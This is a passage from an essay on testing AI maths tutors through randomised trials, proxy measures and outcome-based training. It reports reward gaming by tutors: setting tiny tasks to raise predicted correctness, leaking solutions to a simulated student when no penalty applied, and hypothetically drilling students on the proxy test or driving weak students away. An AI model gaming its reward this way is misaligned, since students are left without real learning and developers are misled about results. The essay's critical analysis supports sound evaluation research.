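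The Sierra Leone trial found the opposite pattern. Its estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one standard deviation above average and only about 0.06 SD for a student who started one below. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that this would widen the gap between students. The statistical evidence is stronger than in Taipei, but the pattern still needs confirming because the plan listed subgroups by English comprehension, grade, gender and age, not by earlier maths scores.

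For a rule that could do serious harm, the developer can set a limit in advance, such as adopting the rule only if the trial rules out a loss of more than 0.1 SD among beginners. This is stricter than requiring only that the trial find no statistically significant harm, since a small trial would rarely find any.

The trial should also measure what the rule displaces. A maths tutor that takes longer to help may leave students less time for history homework or lead them to use another chatbot. Grades in other subjects, a short weekly question about study time, and a confidential question about other AI tools would reveal much of this. In Taipei, for instance, the students with the adaptive order spent more time on the platform, and a school would want to know what they gave up to do so.

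### Validating a quick proxy

Developers cannot wait four weeks to evaluate every change of wording, so between trials they need a quick measure that predicts the delayed outcome. For the maths tutor, one candidate is the share of students who solve a similar problem alone the next day.

It isn't enough to show that students who do well the next day also do well on the later test. Able students will do well on both, whatever the tutor does. The developer needs to know whether *changes to the tutor* that raise the proxy also raise the later score. This takes several randomised comparisons that measure both, as in this invented example:

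| Change to the tutor | Effect on next-day problem | Effect on test four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter hints | +0.05 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Ask for an attempt first | +0.10 SD | +0.05 SD |
| Worked example after two failures | +0.20 SD | +0.07 SD |
| Repeat missed skills a day later | +0.30 SD | +0.12 SD |

The later benefit is about 40% of the next-day benefit. The developer should use this ratio to predict the result of a fifth trial, and rely on the proxy only if the prediction is about right. With 400 students per group, each effect in the table would have a margin of error of about 0.14 SD, which is larger than any of the later effects, so the developer would need far bigger groups, or many more comparisons, to establish such a pattern.

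Suppose the developer then spends a year choosing every change by its next-day score. One new version raises that score by 0.50 SD. From the table, the developer predicts a later gain of 0.20 SD, but the trial measures a gain of only 0.03 SD. The tutor may have learned to drill students on the kind of problem used in the next-day test. Heavy use of a proxy is therefore a reason to check it again, as is a new underlying model, a new subject or age group, or a marked change in how students use the tutor. Repeating the check once a school year is sensible even if nothing obvious has changed.

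### Training a tutor on outcomes

A developer could also train the tutor on student outcomes instead of relying on a rule to improve them. Real outcomes take a long time to observe and depend on much more than one reply, so researchers have mostly trained on predicted outcomes.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, gave each possible reply a score:

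score = *λ* × predicted chance that the student's next answer is correct + (1 − *λ*) × rating for good teaching

One model predicted whether the student's next answer would be correct, and another rated the teaching in the reply. The researchers weighted the two equally (*λ* = 0.5) and trained a small language model to prefer replies with higher scores. The predicted chance of a correct next answer rose to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and the teaching rating was about the same.

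The trained tutor achieved this mainly by setting smaller tasks. In a problem about profit on strawberries, GPT-4o asked the student to recalculate the total, while the trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2. Smaller tasks may be good teaching for a confused student, but they are also the easiest way to get a correct next answer, so a tutor that asks only tiny questions could score very well without the student learning to solve a whole problem. No real student used the tutor. Two human raters preferred its replies on average, but their rankings of how likely each reply was to lead to a correct answer barely agreed with the model's predictions or with each other.

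Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, show what can happen without a check on the teaching. Their tutor practised on a simulated student and got a reward when the student solved the problem after the conversation. The researchers subtracted a penalty if automated graders found that the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly. On 500 new problems, different penalties had these results:

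| Size of the penalty | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution. The simulated student could still see the conversation when it answered, so it could copy the solution, and the reward counted this as success. A small penalty prevented most of these leaks with little downside. But the table can't show which tutor would teach a person best, because no version was tested on how well students perform without help.

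Chung and colleagues also optimised a prediction, but checked the result with a real exam. Their algorithm estimated each student's current skill, speed of learning and likely highest skill level. After every problem, it updated these estimates using a language model's assessment of how many serious attempts the student had made and how productive the chat had been. It then simulated many sequences of problems and chose the next difficulty level from the most promising one.

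Students with the adaptive order also had more productive chats with the tutor, asking for explanations more often and answers less often, though the tutor's instructions were the same for everyone. They finished no more problems than the others, but they spent more time and made more attempts, which statistically accounted for almost all of the gain. Students weren't assigned to spend more time, so this doesn't prove that the time caused the gain. Still, the results suggest that a developer whose answer-withholding rule has disappointing results might do better to change the problems than the rule.

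Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off between scoring every reply, which is easy to train on but also easy to game, and measuring delayed outcomes, which are closer to learning but noisy. Even exam scores can mislead if the data omit students who quit. A tutor that drove weak students away would then appear to raise the average, and training would reward it. The developer should count every student who started and keep at least one outcome out of training.

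### What developers do now

OpenAI ran a randomised trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. Two other groups used versions of study mode that guided students in slightly different ways. OpenAI reports that students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and technical problems had cut some students' study time.

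The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode's instructions helped. If the three groups were about equal in size, a comparison between the two versions would also have reliably detected only differences of about 0.4 SD or more.

OpenAI is now building a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford. Automated graders score students' conversations and track changes such as whether a student gives up less easily. The suite also includes standard tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking, and exam scores where a partner can supply them. A randomised trial to validate the suite is under way, and nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 are taking part in the research. Validation is more important because OpenAI also wants to use the outcomes to improve its models. Most of the suite's measures come from the conversations,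 and they are proxies until someone shows that they predict what students can do alone.

According to Stanford (2025), OpenAI agreed to share data from real classrooms with the university's researchers so that they could study whether some kinds of AI use improve learning. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes an experiment with more than 1,000 students, in which access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning both improved work on a university assignment, though the assignment was not an unaided test.

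In November 2026 OpenAI published a report on its work with governments. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, says that the report doesn't count usage or satisfaction as evidence of learning, and that it advises governments to insist on independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse. The report does not yet include any learning results of its own.

Google has done more to test a finished product. The Sierra Leone trial, with 1,763 students, is part of a planned series across several countries. The AEA RCT Registry lists a maths trial in India (*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, 2025) and, in a 2026 entry, an ongoing science trial there. Google and Fab AI say they want future trials to link particular tutoring moves to learning. A good first step would be to add a group that uses ordinary Gemini.

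### Cost, delay, consent and changing models

Changing the instruction costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is in recruiting and testing students. A developer can save money by working with schools that already set a common exam, and by randomising students instead of classes where possible. If an adequate trial is still too expensive, the developer could test a whole package of rules against none, since the package should have a larger effect and a very small trial of one sentence would be mostly uninformative.

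The delay a full trial causes is a fair reason not to run one on every early idea. Brookings, a think tank, recommends gathering evidence in stages, with quick tests of design choices first and large trials once a tool is stable and shows some promise. For a tutoring rule, that means compliance tests, then a small classroom study, then the full trial. The full trial needn't take years. The Sierra Leone programme lasted eight weeks in each classroom, and Google and Fab AI chose a short trial so that schools wouldn't have to make decisions without any evidence.

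Consent matters even when both versions of the tutor seem harmless, because the trial links private conversations to test scores. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained consent from parents and teachers and agreement from students, and an ethics committee reviewed the plan. Students should decide whether to take part before they know which version they will get, or different kinds of students may volunteer for each group. The developer can explain that the tutor may use different teaching methods without saying which one is on trial. It should also agree in advance to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

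A company that gives every student an untested rule exposes them to unknown effects, as an experiment would, but won't find out what those effects are. Refusing to experiment on students, which some companies may argue is the only ethical choice, therefore doesn't remove the risk.

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. A developer testing an instruction can avoid a mid-trial change by keeping one version of the model running for the trial's participants. If that's impossible, both groups should switch on the same day. The comparison will still be fair, though the result will be an average over the two models.

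An older result can also remain useful if it explains *why* a rule worked, as the evidence of copying does for the Turkish trial. The developer can run a smaller trial on the new model to check whether the explanation still holds, or keep a permanent comparison group. On a platform with 100,000 students, leaving a random 5% without the rule would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.04 SD, if test scores were available for everyone. The developer would then have an outcome test for each new model soon after its release, without setting up another trial.
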